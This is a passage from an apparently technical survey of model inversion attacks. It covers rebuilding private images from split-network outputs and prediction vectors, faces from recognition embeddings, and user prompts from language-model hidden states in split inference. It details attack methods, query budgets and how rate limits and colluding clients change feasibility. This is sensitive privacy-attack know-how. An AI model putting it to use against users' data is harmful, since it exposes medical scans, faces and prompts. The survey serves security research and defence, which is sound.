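| Server using PCAT | About 0.1% to 5% as many as the victim has | Yes | The form of its inputs and outputs | During training, or afterwards with weaker results |
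| Server using SDAR | At least 5% as many as the victim has, in the tests | Yes | The form of its inputs and outputs | During training |
| Server using FORA | 1,000 to 10,000 in the tests | No | The form of its outputs | During training |
| Server with a colluding client | The accomplice's own | No | A working copy | During training or afterwards |

Most of these attacks need little computation. With SDAR running, a round of training at level 7 took 0.174 seconds on half of a data-centre graphics processor, so the full 20,000 rounds would take about an hour. UnSplit, however, has to run a new search for every batch, and this took nearly two hours for 128 images. A colluding pair only has to train a decoder, without a stand-in or discriminators.

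A copy would mainly remove the mismatch between the stand-in and the real client model, because the accomplice can supply true pairs of inputs and outputs. Erdoğan and colleagues found that, to match UnSplit's PSNR on MNIST, He and colleagues' black-box attack had to query the client model with 12 images at the shallowest split and 70 at the fourth split point. For CIFAR-10, it needed 42 and 71. An accomplice could supply that many from a single day's scans. In the two-number example, one pair is enough to resolve what the discriminator could not, because running (3, 1) through the true client model produces (7, 4), not (5, 4).

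A copy would also remove the need for labels and for images from the right classes, since a decoder learns from any image and its output. SDAR occasionally fails to converge in the U-shaped setting, and the server has to start again. With a copy, the attackers could check each reconstruction by running it through f1 and rejecting it if the output was far from v. This check would catch the worst mistakes, but it would not prove a reconstruction correct, because different images can produce nearly the same output.

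A copy cannot restore details that f1 has discarded, so a colluding pair also does worse at deeper splits. Zhu and colleagues did not train a decoder on the true client model, so it is unclear how much of SDAR's 15% pixel error at level 7 comes from lost detail and how much from an imperfect stand-in. At level 4, the typical error is already 9%, so an accomplice can add much less. The identity checks that Titcombe and colleagues recommend would give a client little protection at that level, because the server can reconstruct the images alone.

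## Reconstruction from the final prediction alone

The server model computes its prediction from v, so a server that holds v learns nothing more about the input by inverting the prediction. But predictions are shared more widely than intermediate outputs. A hospital may pass a finding to an insurer, and people post the scores that face-rating apps give them. Someone who sees only these results has the output of the whole model, F(x) = f2(f1(x)). For a classifier, this is usually a list of class probabilities, called the prediction vector.

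Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) trained a decoder to reconstruct images from a classifier's prediction vectors (*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*). The work appeared at a security conference the same year, with a fourth author, as *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Their attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights, architecture or training data, but can submit images to it and read its predictions.

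### Nine numbers for 784 pixels

A digit classifier returns ten probabilities that sum to one, so only nine of them are independent. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, or about 87 for each independent probability. If those nine probabilities were weighted sums of the pixels, there would be at least 775 independent ways to change the image without changing the prediction.

The tenth number disappears in the last step of the classifier. The final layer produces ten unrestricted scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

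pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker can recover the logits only up to that constant, as zᵢ = log pᵢ + c. Yang and colleagues give the decoder the recovered logits instead of the raw probabilities because softmax turns small scores into probabilities that are close together. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, but their logarithms differ by 4.6.

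The count of free numbers is only a rough guide to what an attacker can recover. A few numbers for slant, width and stroke thickness would describe much of the variation between handwritten digits, even though each image has 784 pixels. The count also depends on the classifier. The face classifier in the same experiments covers 530 people and takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, so it returns 529 free numbers, or about one for every eight pixels.

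### Training on truncated predictions

Many services release only the few highest scores, and users may share only some of those. Yang and colleagues represent this by keeping the m largest values in the vector and setting the rest to zero. For instance, with m = 2,

trunc₂(0.7, 0.04, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03) = (0.7, 0, 0.15, 0, 0)

The attacker submits auxiliary images aᵢ to the classifier, truncates each prediction to the length that the victim reveals, and trains the decoder g to minimise the average of

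‖g(truncₘ(F(aᵢ))) − aᵢ‖²

Truncating the training vectors discards information that the attacker has, but a decoder trained on full vectors learns to rely on the small values. The victim's vector arrives without those values, so it is unlike anything in that decoder's training set. Training on truncated vectors teaches the decoder to extract as much as possible from the values that remain.

The positions of those values also carry information. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten people out of 530, so a vector with ten scores amounts to a detailed list of lookalikes. This probably explains why the decoder can learn from photographs of strangers. The classifier scores each stranger's resemblance to the 530 people it was trained to recognize, and the decoder learns what kind of face produces each mixture of scores.

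### Results on faces and digits

For the main face experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of 48,579 photographs from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces. The classifier identified the right person in 85.7% of the remaining photographs. They trained the decoder on 195,727 photographs from another celebrity collection, CelebA, after removing photographs of the 296 people who appeared in both.

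With full prediction vectors, the decoder reconstructed faces of people who were not in its training data. The results were better when the auxiliary photographs came from FaceScrub itself, and poor when they were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. In a similar test on MNIST images resized to 32 × 32 pixels, the classifier was trained on five digits and the decoder on the other five. The decoder still produced fairly accurate images of the digits it was not trained on.

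They then truncated the face predictions to 10, 50 and 100 scores and the digit predictions to three and five. Decoders trained on full vectors produced meaningless images when few scores remained. Those trained on truncated vectors produced recognisable images at every level, but the faces became more generic with fewer scores. For example, one victim's photograph showed the face from the side, but the reconstruction faced forward with 10 or 50 scores and turned to the side only with 100.

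When Yang and colleagues retrained the face classifier on only 10 or 50 people, reconstructions from the full prediction vector again showed a generic version of the person.

Most of this evidence is printed examples. The preprint gives reconstruction errors only for a separate experiment, in which the classifier and decoder initially trained on the same photographs. Adding CelebA to the decoder's training set reduced the error on new faces from 0.1072 to 0.0083. A plausible reason is that a classifier is unusually confident about images it was trained on, so its predictions for them are a poor guide to its predictions for new ones. Yang and colleagues do not say how they scaled these errors, so the figures cannot be compared with the mean squared errors from other attacks.

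The same experiment included a malicious developer who trains the classifier and decoder together so that the predictions keep more of the image. Joint training reduced the error to 0.0085 without extra photographs, but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. The extra photographs therefore helped the attacker about as much as control over the classifier's training.

### Testing for the individual

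A classifier is trained to give every 7 the same answer. If two different 7s both produce a probability close to 1 for that class, a decoder trained on squared error returns nearly the same average 7 for both. The smaller scores may still distinguish them. For example, a narrow 7 might receive 0.98 for 7 and 0.015 for 1, while a 7 with a curled top receives 0.98 for 7 and 0.015 for 9. Keeping the two highest scores preserves this difference, which would be lost if only the highest were kept.

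An ordinary accuracy score can miss the distinction, because an average 7 resembles most 7s. A better test takes two inputs from the same class, x₁ and x₂, that differ visibly and that neither the classifier nor the decoder has trained on. The tester reconstructs both, as r₁ and r₂. If the two reconstructions are the same, the decoder has recovered only the class. If they differ, the tester checks whether they differ in the right way:

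(r₁ − r₂) · (x₁ − x₂) > 0

The dot product multiplies the difference between two originals by the difference between their reconstructions at each pixel, then adds up the results. It is positive exactly when pairing each reconstruction with its own original gives a smaller total squared error than swapping them. Suppose the originals are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their reconstructions are (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2). Both reconstructions are close to the average, (2, 2), but the dot product is 0.4 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−2) = 1.6, so some individual detail has survived. Random differences would give a positive result about half the time, so the test needs many pairs.

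Yang and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. The face that turned sideways suggests that longer vectors carry details of a particular photograph, but it is only one example. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018), reconstructions from the logits of an MNIST digit classifier preserved the style and orientation of the handwriting, which is further evidence that final scores can retain details of an individual input.

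The test matters more when the reconstructed images look realistic. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) describes using an image generator to reconstruct 256 × 256 face images from only 40 logits, one for each attribute, such as high cheekbones. Average agreement on the attributes was 92.3%, but this mostly confirms what the logits already contained. Each reconstruction is one sample from the many faces that fit the same scores, so it can match all 40 attributes and still show a different person.

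### Synthesising an input for a chosen class

Some attacks do not use a victim's prediction. In *GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019), the attacker picks a class and looks for images that the classifier assigns to it. The attacker has no auxiliary images and knows only the form of the classifier's inputs and outputs.

The attack trains an image generator and a surrogate that imitates the classifier. In each round, the attacker submits generated images and pure noise to the real classifier and trains the surrogate to match its predictions. The attacker then holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator until the surrogate assigns the generated images to the chosen class. The attacker needs the surrogate because the real classifier does not provide the gradients used to adjust the generator.

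Individual reconstructions were noisy, so for each class Aïvodji and colleagues combined about 1,000 of them into one filtered image. They showed the results for MNIST digits to 13 people, who named the right digit 55% of the time for the simplest of five classifiers and 21% of the time for the most complex, a convolutional network. An attack required 320,000 queries on average, which takes about six hours at 70 milliseconds per query.

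High confidence from the networks did not guarantee that people could recognise the digit. In the attacks on one small network, the surrogate assigned all the generated images to the intended class. All 13 participants recognised the generated 3, but only one recognised the 9.

If two people had each submitted a 7, GAMIN would produce the same image for both, because it does not use either person's prediction. At best, the image shows what the classifier treats as a typical 7. Yang and colleagues' decoder can also produce an image that represents a class if the attacker trains it with m = 1 and then gives it a vector with 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. Used this way against the FaceScrub classifier, it produced recognisable frontal faces, whatever the angle of the photographs in the training set. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues class the output of Yang and colleagues'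 main attack as an "input-like image" rather than one that represents a class.

### Face embeddings

Some networks have to tell individuals apart in their final output. A face-recognition system turns each photograph into an embedding, often of 512 numbers, and training moves embeddings of the same person together and those of different people apart. The embeddings also distinguish people who were not in the training set. The system typically compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

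*Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs faces from embeddings produced by ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. The attacker has the victim's embedding and can query ArcFace, but has no face photographs to train a decoder. The search starts from a blurred oval. At each step, the attacker adds various soft grey blobs to the current picture, submits every version to ArcFace, and keeps the one whose embedding best matches the victim's in direction and length. Each reconstruction takes 300,000 queries.

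For 100 people outside ArcFace's training set, the reconstructions reached an average cosine similarity of 0.90, measured by ArcFace. But the search had selected every blob to raise that score, and a picture can score highly without looking like the person or even like a face. The researchers therefore checked the results with FaceNet, a recognition network the search had not used, and the similarity fell to 0.45. NbNet, an earlier decoder they retrained for comparison, scored 0.25 with ArcFace and 0.34 with FaceNet, so the search's lead was much smaller on the independent check.

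*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) presents DarkerBB, an attack that uses only a similarity score between each submitted picture and the victim's record, without access to the embedding. It builds each picture from an average face and 1,024 patterns of variation, which the attacker calculates from public photographs. At each step, it tries a random change in both directions, compares the two scores, and moves towards the higher one. A reconstruction takes about 40,000 queries.

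To test the results, they replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a reconstruction, and measured how often a recognition network correctly judged whether pairs showed the same person. These are the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, for attacks on ArcFace:

| Image in the pair | Accuracy with ArcFace | Accuracy with FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 99.83% | 99.18% |
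| Blob search (2020) | 89.10% | 75.07% |
| DarkerBB (2025) | 99.78% | 92.23% |

DarkerBB did better with fewer queries and less information, probably because every picture it tries already resembles a face. It can still overfit to the network under attack. In longer searches, similarity measured with ArcFace kept rising, while similarity measured with FaceNet levelled off and then tended to fall.

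In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) train a small network to convert the victim's embedding into the format an existing face generator accepts. They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs of people who were not in the small network's training data. Four other recognition systems, set to accept a stranger 1% of the time, accepted an average of 83.7% of the reconstructions from one target network and 77.2% from another. Success fell to 63.3% on small, low-resolution photographs.

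Han and colleagues also tried incomplete embeddings, filling the missing positions with zeros. ArcFace still accepted 32.5% of the reconstructions made from less than 30% of an embedding's numbers. They had trained the translation network only on complete embeddings, so training it on incomplete ones, as Yang and colleagues did with truncated predictions, might improve this result.

An embedding retains more information about the person's identity than about the particular photograph. The model that produces it is trained to ignore pose, lighting and expression, so two photographs of one person should give similar reconstructions. Han and colleagues instruct the generator to produce a front portrait every time, so the pose in the result does not come from the victim's photograph, though this hardly matters to someone trying to identify the victim.

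### What an accomplice adds to an open service

When anyone can query a service, an attacker can collect matched pairs without an accomplice. Having a copy of the model would still let the attacker avoid fees and query limits. Training a decoder on CelebA takes one query per image, or nearly 200,000, and DarkerBB needs 40,000 queries for each new face. According to the 2025 paper, a query rate limit could make its attack impractical.

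The colluding client's more valuable contribution is the victim's output. An open service returns predictions only for the attacker's own queries, but an accomplice inside an organisation that stores results could supply other users' prediction vectors, perhaps with all 530 scores where the public sees only five. DarkerBB is an exception because each similarity score already depends on the victim's record.

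An accomplice's well-matched data would help here too, since Yang and colleagues' decoder improved as its training images became more like the victim's. Scans the classifier was not trained on would probably be the most useful. But if the accomplice runs the server of a split network, it can give the attacker v directly, so the attacker no longer has to work from the prediction.

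## Image generators used as decoders

When a client model discards some of an image's detail, a decoder trained on squared error returns a blurred average. An attacker can replace the blur with sharp detail by using an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures. Reconstructions from deep split points then look much more convincing, but it is harder to tell which details came from the victim.

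### Estimating gradients from queries

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, considered an attacker who can query the client model but has no images like the victim's. This attacker can collect outputs but does not have the originals that a decoder should reproduce. Yin and colleagues therefore compare outputs instead of images. The decoder g turns an output v into an image, the attacker submits that image to the client model, and training reduces

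‖f1(g(v)) − v‖² + λ · TV(g(v))

This is nearly the same quantity as in the white-box search, but the attacker adjusts a decoder instead of a single image.

To improve the decoder, the attacker must know how changing the image would change the first term. A white-box attacker calculates this from the weights. The black-box version of Ginver estimates it by adding a faint random pattern to the generated image x̂, querying f1, then subtracting the same pattern and querying again. With n queries, the estimate is

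gradient ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σ δᵢ · D(x̂ + σδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is a random pattern, σ is its strength, and D is the squared distance between the resulting output and v.

The two-number client model, f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b), shows why this works. The victim sent (7, 4), and the current guess is (0, 0). The squared distance between the model's output and (7, 4) is 61.45 at (0.1, 0) and 68.65 at (−0.1, 0). Dividing the difference, −7.2, by the change of 0.2 in a gives −36, the same gradient that the white-box attacker calculated. Two more queries give −22 for b.

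A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but Yin and colleagues make only 50 queries per generated image, in 25 random directions, so each gradient estimate is rough. Training also needs many of these estimates. Their CIFAR-10 decoder trained on about 7,200 outputs, so using each output once takes about 360,000 queries. They do not report the total number of queries.

Yin and colleagues describe Ginver as the first black-box attack to work without auxiliary data, although He and colleagues trained a decoder on random noise, which did not need any either. An attacker who can make 360,000 queries could also submit public photographs and collect exact pairs of inputs and outputs.

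On CIFAR-10 and on greyscale faces from FaceScrub, the black-box reconstructions had an SSIM above 0.8 when the client ran four convolutional layers. When the client ran all the convolutional layers, they were hard to make out, whereas the white-box version reached a median SSIM of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on the faces. Both versions receive the same v, so the difference must come from the black-box version's estimated gradients, not from missing information.

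### Diffusion guided by the client's output

Ginver's only built-in knowledge of images is its smoothness penalty. In 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *DIA*, used a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the attacker mixes an image x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √γ · x + √(1 − γ) · ε

The image is almost clean when γ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when γ is close to 0. The network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image and the client model's output for x. The attack starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over 1,000 steps, using the victim's v as a guide at each step.

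The attack depends heavily on how v enters the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues added a companion network that supplies v at every level of the model. When they instead used cross-attention, a common way to guide generators with text, the SSIM after the fourth convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

DIA was trained on 40,000 queried pairs. After the fourth convolutional layer, it scored 31.77 dB, compared with 23.38 dB for the plain decoder of He and colleagues. After the sixth, DIA scored 19.84 dB and the plain decoder 19.50 dB. DIA's diffusion model was much better at using detail still in v, but it barely improved pixel accuracy once the client model had discarded that detail.

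### Correcting a code inside a generator

DIA uses the same pairs to learn both what images look like and how to decode v. FIA-Flow, an attack from *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), separates the two tasks. It starts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public generator already trained on a vast collection of pictures, and uses the pairs to connect the client model to it.

Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures. Its encoder, Enc, turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder, Dec, turns the code back into an image. The possible codes make up the latent space. FIA-Flow tries to find the code that Enc would have produced from the victim's image, in three steps:

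1. An alignment network turns v into a first guess at the code, z.
2. A correction network, adapted from Stable Diffusion's own denoising network, predicts what is wrong with z and adjusts it.
3. Dec turns the corrected code into an image.

The attacker trains the alignment network first. For each training pair, the attacker has the image x and can calculate its true code, Enc(x), so training reduces the squared distance between that code and the network's output z, plus the pixel difference between Dec(z) and x. Deep layers tend to output many small grids of numbers, which the network rearranges into fewer, larger ones. For example, four 7 × 7 grids become one 14 × 14 grid.

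Decoding z straight away gives a blurred picture, partly because z differs from the codes that Dec encountered in its own training. The correction network learns to fix this by flow matching, a method of moving points from one distribution to another. The attacker draws a straight line from the guess to the true code:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · Enc(x)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in the constant direction Enc(x) − z. The correction network c learns to predict this direction from points along the line. Ordinary generation starts from random noise and usually takes many small steps. FIA-Flow starts from a reasonable guess and takes one:

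corrected code = z + c(z, 0)

Training this step with squared error alone would not make it sharpen the image. Suppose two codes, (1, 3) and (3, 1), are equally likely for a given v, and the alignment network returns their average, (2, 2). The true correction is (−1, 1) half the time and (1, −1) the other half, so the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is (0, 0), which is no correction.

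Ren and colleagues therefore also train the correction network to reduce LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce in an image-recognition network. Blur tends to raise LPIPS, so this training favours a sharp image. But when v fits both codes equally well, training cannot reveal which code belongs to the victim.

### Results at different depths

Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and tested it on 1,000 others. One of their targets was ResNet-50, a classifier whose convolutional blocks come in four stages. They split it after the third block of each stage. Accuracy in this table is how often a ResNet-50 classifier assigns the reconstruction to the original's class:

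| Stage of the split | PSNR without correction | PSNR with correction | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.86 dB | 30.01 dB | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 29.59 dB | 29.65 dB | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 26.36 dB | 26.29 dB | 32.0% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 20.36 dB | 20.31 dB | 4.4% | 36.8% |

The stage 3 result matters more in practice than the stage 4 result, because at the stage 4 split the client runs every convolutional layer and leaves the server almost nothing to compute. At the stage 3 split, the client runs ten of the 16 blocks, and the reconstructions are almost as recognisable as those from stage 1.

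The attack also worked on other kinds of network. It scored 20.13 dB and 42.8% accuracy after the last block of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and 20.90 dB and 23.6% accuracy on the object detector YOLO11n.

The other attacks in the comparison all use the client model's weights. At stage 4, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 13.55 dB and 0% accuracy. Deep Image Prior, which searches over the weights of an untrained image network instead of over pixels, scored 13.60 dB and 27.3%. The classifier used to measure accuracy was also a ResNet-50, which may have favoured Deep Image Prior because it adjusts the image until ResNet-50 responds in the right way.

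FIA-Flow therefore did better than several attackers who had more access. But the results do not include DIA or an ordinary decoder, the black-box attacks FIA-Flow would replace. They also leave out white-box attacks that use a generator, such as *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), which searches for an image using a pre-trained diffusion model.

### Realistic detail and recovered detail

At stages 3 and 4, the correction made the pictures much easier to recognise but slightly less accurate pixel by pixel. A generator can add sharp fur, brickwork or facial features that were never in the victim's image, so a realistic picture is not evidence that the attack recovered that image.

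In the example with two equally likely codes, returning the average, (2, 2), gives a squared error of 2 every time. Returning one of the realistic codes gives 0 when it is right and 8 when it is wrong, an average of 4. In general, choosing at random among the possible answers gives twice the squared error of returning their average, on average, which lowers the PSNR by 3 dB.

FIA-Flow's single step lowered the PSNR at stage 4 by only 0.05 dB, so it cannot have added many large wrong details. When Ren and colleagues used ten smaller steps, the PSNR fell by another 1.1 dB. Yet the share of reconstructions that a language model classified as consistent with the originals, by comparing descriptions of both, rose from 18.0% to 38.3%. Both changes would be expected if the generator were adding more specific details, some of them wrong.

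The accuracy figures show that the correction uses information from v, because random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. However, they do not show that it recovers the individual image, because if the victim photographed a lighthouse, a picture of any typical lighthouse would count as correct.

The available measures differ in how easily an invented detail can pass:

| Measure | What it checks | Can a convincing invention score well? | Reported for FIA-Flow |
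|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR and SSIM | Pixels or patches against the original | Rarely | Yes |
| LPIPS | Responses inside an image network | To some extent | Yes |
| Classifier agreement | The class | Yes, if the class is right | Yes |
| Description agreement | The general scene | Yes, if the scene is right | Yes |
| Object matching | The kinds and positions of objects | Only if the positions are right | Yes |
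| NIQE and MANIQA | The quality of the reconstruction alone | Yes | Yes |
| Identity matching | Whether both images show the same person | Only if the face matches | No |

NIQE and MANIQA score an image's quality without comparing it to the original. In the tests on AlexNet, a variant of Deep Image Prior had the best NIQE score of six attacks, although its PSNR was only 11.07 dB and its accuracy was 1.2%.

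*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a study of medical images, uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID) as one measure of reconstruction fidelity. FID compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the originals, so it would stay the same even if an attacker assigned every reconstructed scan to the wrong patient.

Lower pixel error does not always mean a better reconstruction. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) tested several versions of a diffusion attack on models that process both pictures and text. The version with the lowest pixel error produced semantically meaningless images.

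Comparing descriptions can also miss the loss of identifying details. One photograph in the supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* shows runners, some wearing shirts with Texas A&M and Reliant Energy logos. The language model's description of the stage 4 reconstruction mentions coloured sportswear, unspecified text on the clothing and blurred faces, but the model still judged the two images consistent. FIA-Flow had recovered the kind of event but nothing that would identify a runner.

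The score also depends on which model rates the reconstructions. For the same stage 4 reconstructions, 18.0% were rated consistent by GPT-4o-mini and 66.2% by Qwen2-VL. FIA-Flow scored higher than the other attacks with both models, so the measure may be useful for ranking attacks, but it does not reliably estimate the share of images that leak.

Ren and colleagues do not report identity matching, which would be the most relevant test if the secret were who appears in a photograph. A recognition network that the attack has not queried could do the matching, as FaceNet did in the earlier tests on faces. For images of other subjects, an evaluator could use the earlier test with two images of the same class.

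### Training images from another source

Ren and colleagues also tested FIA-Flow on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, after training it only on ImageNet. Its PSNR fell from 30.01 dB on ImageNet to 27.00 dB on COCO at stage 1, and from 20.31 to 19.12 dB at stage 4. The three white-box searches use no training images, yet at stage 1 two of them also lost about 2 dB, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's lost about 0.5 dB. COCO photographs are apparently somewhat harder to reconstruct, so the mismatch between training and test images probably accounts for only part of FIA-Flow's decline at stage 1.

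For this test, *What Your Features Reveal* reports what share of objects an object detector found again in the reconstruction. An object counted only if its class matched and the two bounding boxes overlapped by at least half of their combined area. At stage 4, the detector found 23.6% of the objects with the correction and 5.7% without it. This is the strongest evidence that the correction brings out real information from a deep split, because a generator is unlikely to place objects correctly from the class alone. However, the score does not penalise invented objects, such as a backpack that the detector reported in a rival attack's reconstruction of a baseball game.

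DIA also transferred well between datasets. When Chen and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier with a model trained on Tiny ImageNet, minus 35 classes that might overlap with CIFAR-10, the PSNR fell by only about 0.3 dB at both split points.

All of these collections contain ordinary photographs, which also make up most of Stable Diffusion's training data. Hospital scans would differ from that data much more. A generator trained mostly on healthy scans might replace a small tumour with normal tissue, and the result would look just as convincing.

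### Pair counts, copies and query limits

When Ren and colleagues reduced the number of training pairs at stage 4 from 4,096 to 128, PSNR fell from 20.31 to 19.01 dB and accuracy fell from 36.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy with 256 pairs was 31.1%, higher than the 27.7% with 1,024, so differences of a few points may be noise. The 128 photographs could cover at most 128 of the 1,000 classes, so most of the knowledge of what the classes look like must have come from Stable Diffusion. Additional pairs might help more at shallower splits, where v contains more detail to extract.

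A plain decoder can also train on a few thousand pairs. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) collected 5,000 pairs for a convolutional decoder and trained it on 4,000 of them. FIA-Flow's advantage is therefore clearest at the lower end of its range of training-set sizes.

Suppose a service allows each user 100 queries a day. The limit would affect the attacks very differently:

| Attack | Queries | Time at 100 a day |
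|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, smallest training set | 128 | 2 days |
| FIA-Flow, main experiments | 4,096 | 41 days |
| DIA | 40,000 | 400 days |
| Ginver, each CIFAR-10 output used once | 360,000 | Nearly 10 years |

The limit would make Ginver impractical and DIA very slow, but collecting FIA-Flow's smallest training set would look like two days of ordinary use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *From Head to Tail* that existing black-box attacks on training data need an impractical number of queries, but operators of split networks cannot rely on attacks against them needing that many.

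An outsider would also need the victim's v. A curious server already has it, so it needs only an ordinary user's account for submitting images.

The limit does not affect a colluding client, which can generate even DIA's 40,000 pairs offline on its own copy of f1. The client could also use the white-box version of Ginver, which avoids estimating gradients.

FIA-Flow needs so few pairs that an accomplice's unlimited queries matter less than in earlier attacks, though the accomplice's images may matter more. A few hundred scans from a similar hospital could be enough to train the alignment network on the v that scans produce, and the accomplice could retrain the generator on a larger archive. Ren and colleagues tested only photographs, so we don't know how many scans either step would need.

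## Prompts recovered from language models

A reconstructed sentence can match the original word for word, whereas a reconstructed photograph is nearly always an approximation. This is because of how a language model represents a prompt, the text a user submits.

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the words and pieces of words in its fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a table. Unlike the face embeddings described earlier, which each summarise a whole photograph, a token embedding represents a single token and is the same in every sentence.

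The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. At each position, a block combines the numbers there with those at earlier positions to produce an updated list called the hidden state. The hidden state for "bank" can therefore reflect whether "river" came before it.

If the client runs the first few blocks, its intermediate output v consists of one hidden state per token. For a 100-token prompt to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the client sends 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes only about 17 bits, and each vector can easily hold that much information.

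### Why a finite vocabulary allows exact recovery

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: "fever" with the embedding (1, 0), "cough" with (0, 3) and "rash" with (2, 2). The client sends only the sum of the two numbers, so the possible outputs are 1, 3 and 4. In the earlier example with the same client model, an output of 4 could have come from (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1). Here only (2, 2) is in the vocabulary, so the victim must have typed "rash". If rounding or noise changed the output to 3.8, "rash" would still be the closest match.

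Digital images also have a finite number of possible values, usually 256 levels per colour channel. But neighbouring levels produce almost the same output, and an attacker gains little by telling them apart. Token embeddings are usually further apart, so a somewhat inaccurate guess at an embedding can still lead to the right token.

In GPT-2, Llama and similar models, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore find the first token, use it to find the second, and continue to the end. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, but testing one position at a time takes at most 10 × 50,257 checks, or about 500,000.

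### ActInv: searching for the embeddings

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) presents ActInv, an attack on split inference by an honest-but-curious server. The server has all the weights of the language model, including the client's blocks and the embedding table, so the attack is white-box. Its results show what a server can do with a full copy of the client model.

Tokens are separate items in a list, so the server cannot adjust one gradually as it would a pixel. ActInv searches over embeddings instead:

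1. The server picks a random embedding from the table for each position in the prompt.
2. It runs these embeddings through the client's blocks and compares the result with v.
3. It uses the gradient to adjust all the embeddings at once, and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest one in the table and reads off the token.

This is essentially the white-box search of He and colleagues, but it compares output vectors by angle and ends with a vocabulary lookup instead of using a smoothness penalty.

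Fan and Wang tested ActInv on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Falcon3, with the first five blocks on the client. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of conversations between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens. Precision is the percentage of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the percentage of original tokens that the attack recovers. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, and has a maximum of 1. These are results for five of the ten models:

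| Model | AlpacaEval precision / recall | AlpacaEval ROUGE-L | iCliniq precision / recall | iCliniq ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 / 98.54 | 0.96 | 99.81 / 98.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.91 / 99.31 | 0.98 | 99.82 / 99.28 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 / 99.49 | 0.99 | 99.90 / 99.47 | 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 / 92.25 | 0.90 | 96.81 / 92.10 | 0.91 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 / 99.14 | 0.99 | 99.20 / 99.12 | 0.99 |

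Recovery was nearly complete for most models and weakest for the smallest Falcon model. But the precision and recall scores are probably not the exact share of positions that ActInv got right. ActInv returns one token per position, so the reconstruction is as long as the original, and precision should equal recall if both count matching tokens. For Falcon3-1B, they differ by more than three points. Fan and Wang may have converted the tokens back into text before comparing them, or counted repeated tokens differently.

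The experiments varied the split depth only on Qwen3-0.6B, with half the numbers in v set to zero to make the attack harder. With two blocks on the client, precision on AlpacaEval was 99.76% and recall was 98.89%. With seven, they fell to 77.74% and 69.82%. On the longer medical prompts, precision with seven blocks was 86.81% and recall was 75.81%. These figures probably overstate the protection that depth alone provides, because the client was also deleting information from v.

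On Qwen3-8B, an attack on an AlpacaEval prompt took an average of 7.2 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That is slow for a server with millions of users but practical for targeting a particular person.

### A unique answer that can be hard to find

Nikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts produce different hidden states with probability 1. The proof assumes that the model's initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training uses gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It doesn't rule out a model built by hand to give every prompt the same output.

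The result holds at any depth, so the conditional entropy H(x | v) introduced earlier is zero at every split point, as long as the client sends exact hidden states. A deeper split in an image classifier can permanently discard detail, but in a language model it may only make the prompt harder to find. Fan and Wang suggest that lost information partly explains why ActInv did worse with more blocks. The theorem makes that unlikely for intact hidden states, but not for those with half their numbers set to zero.

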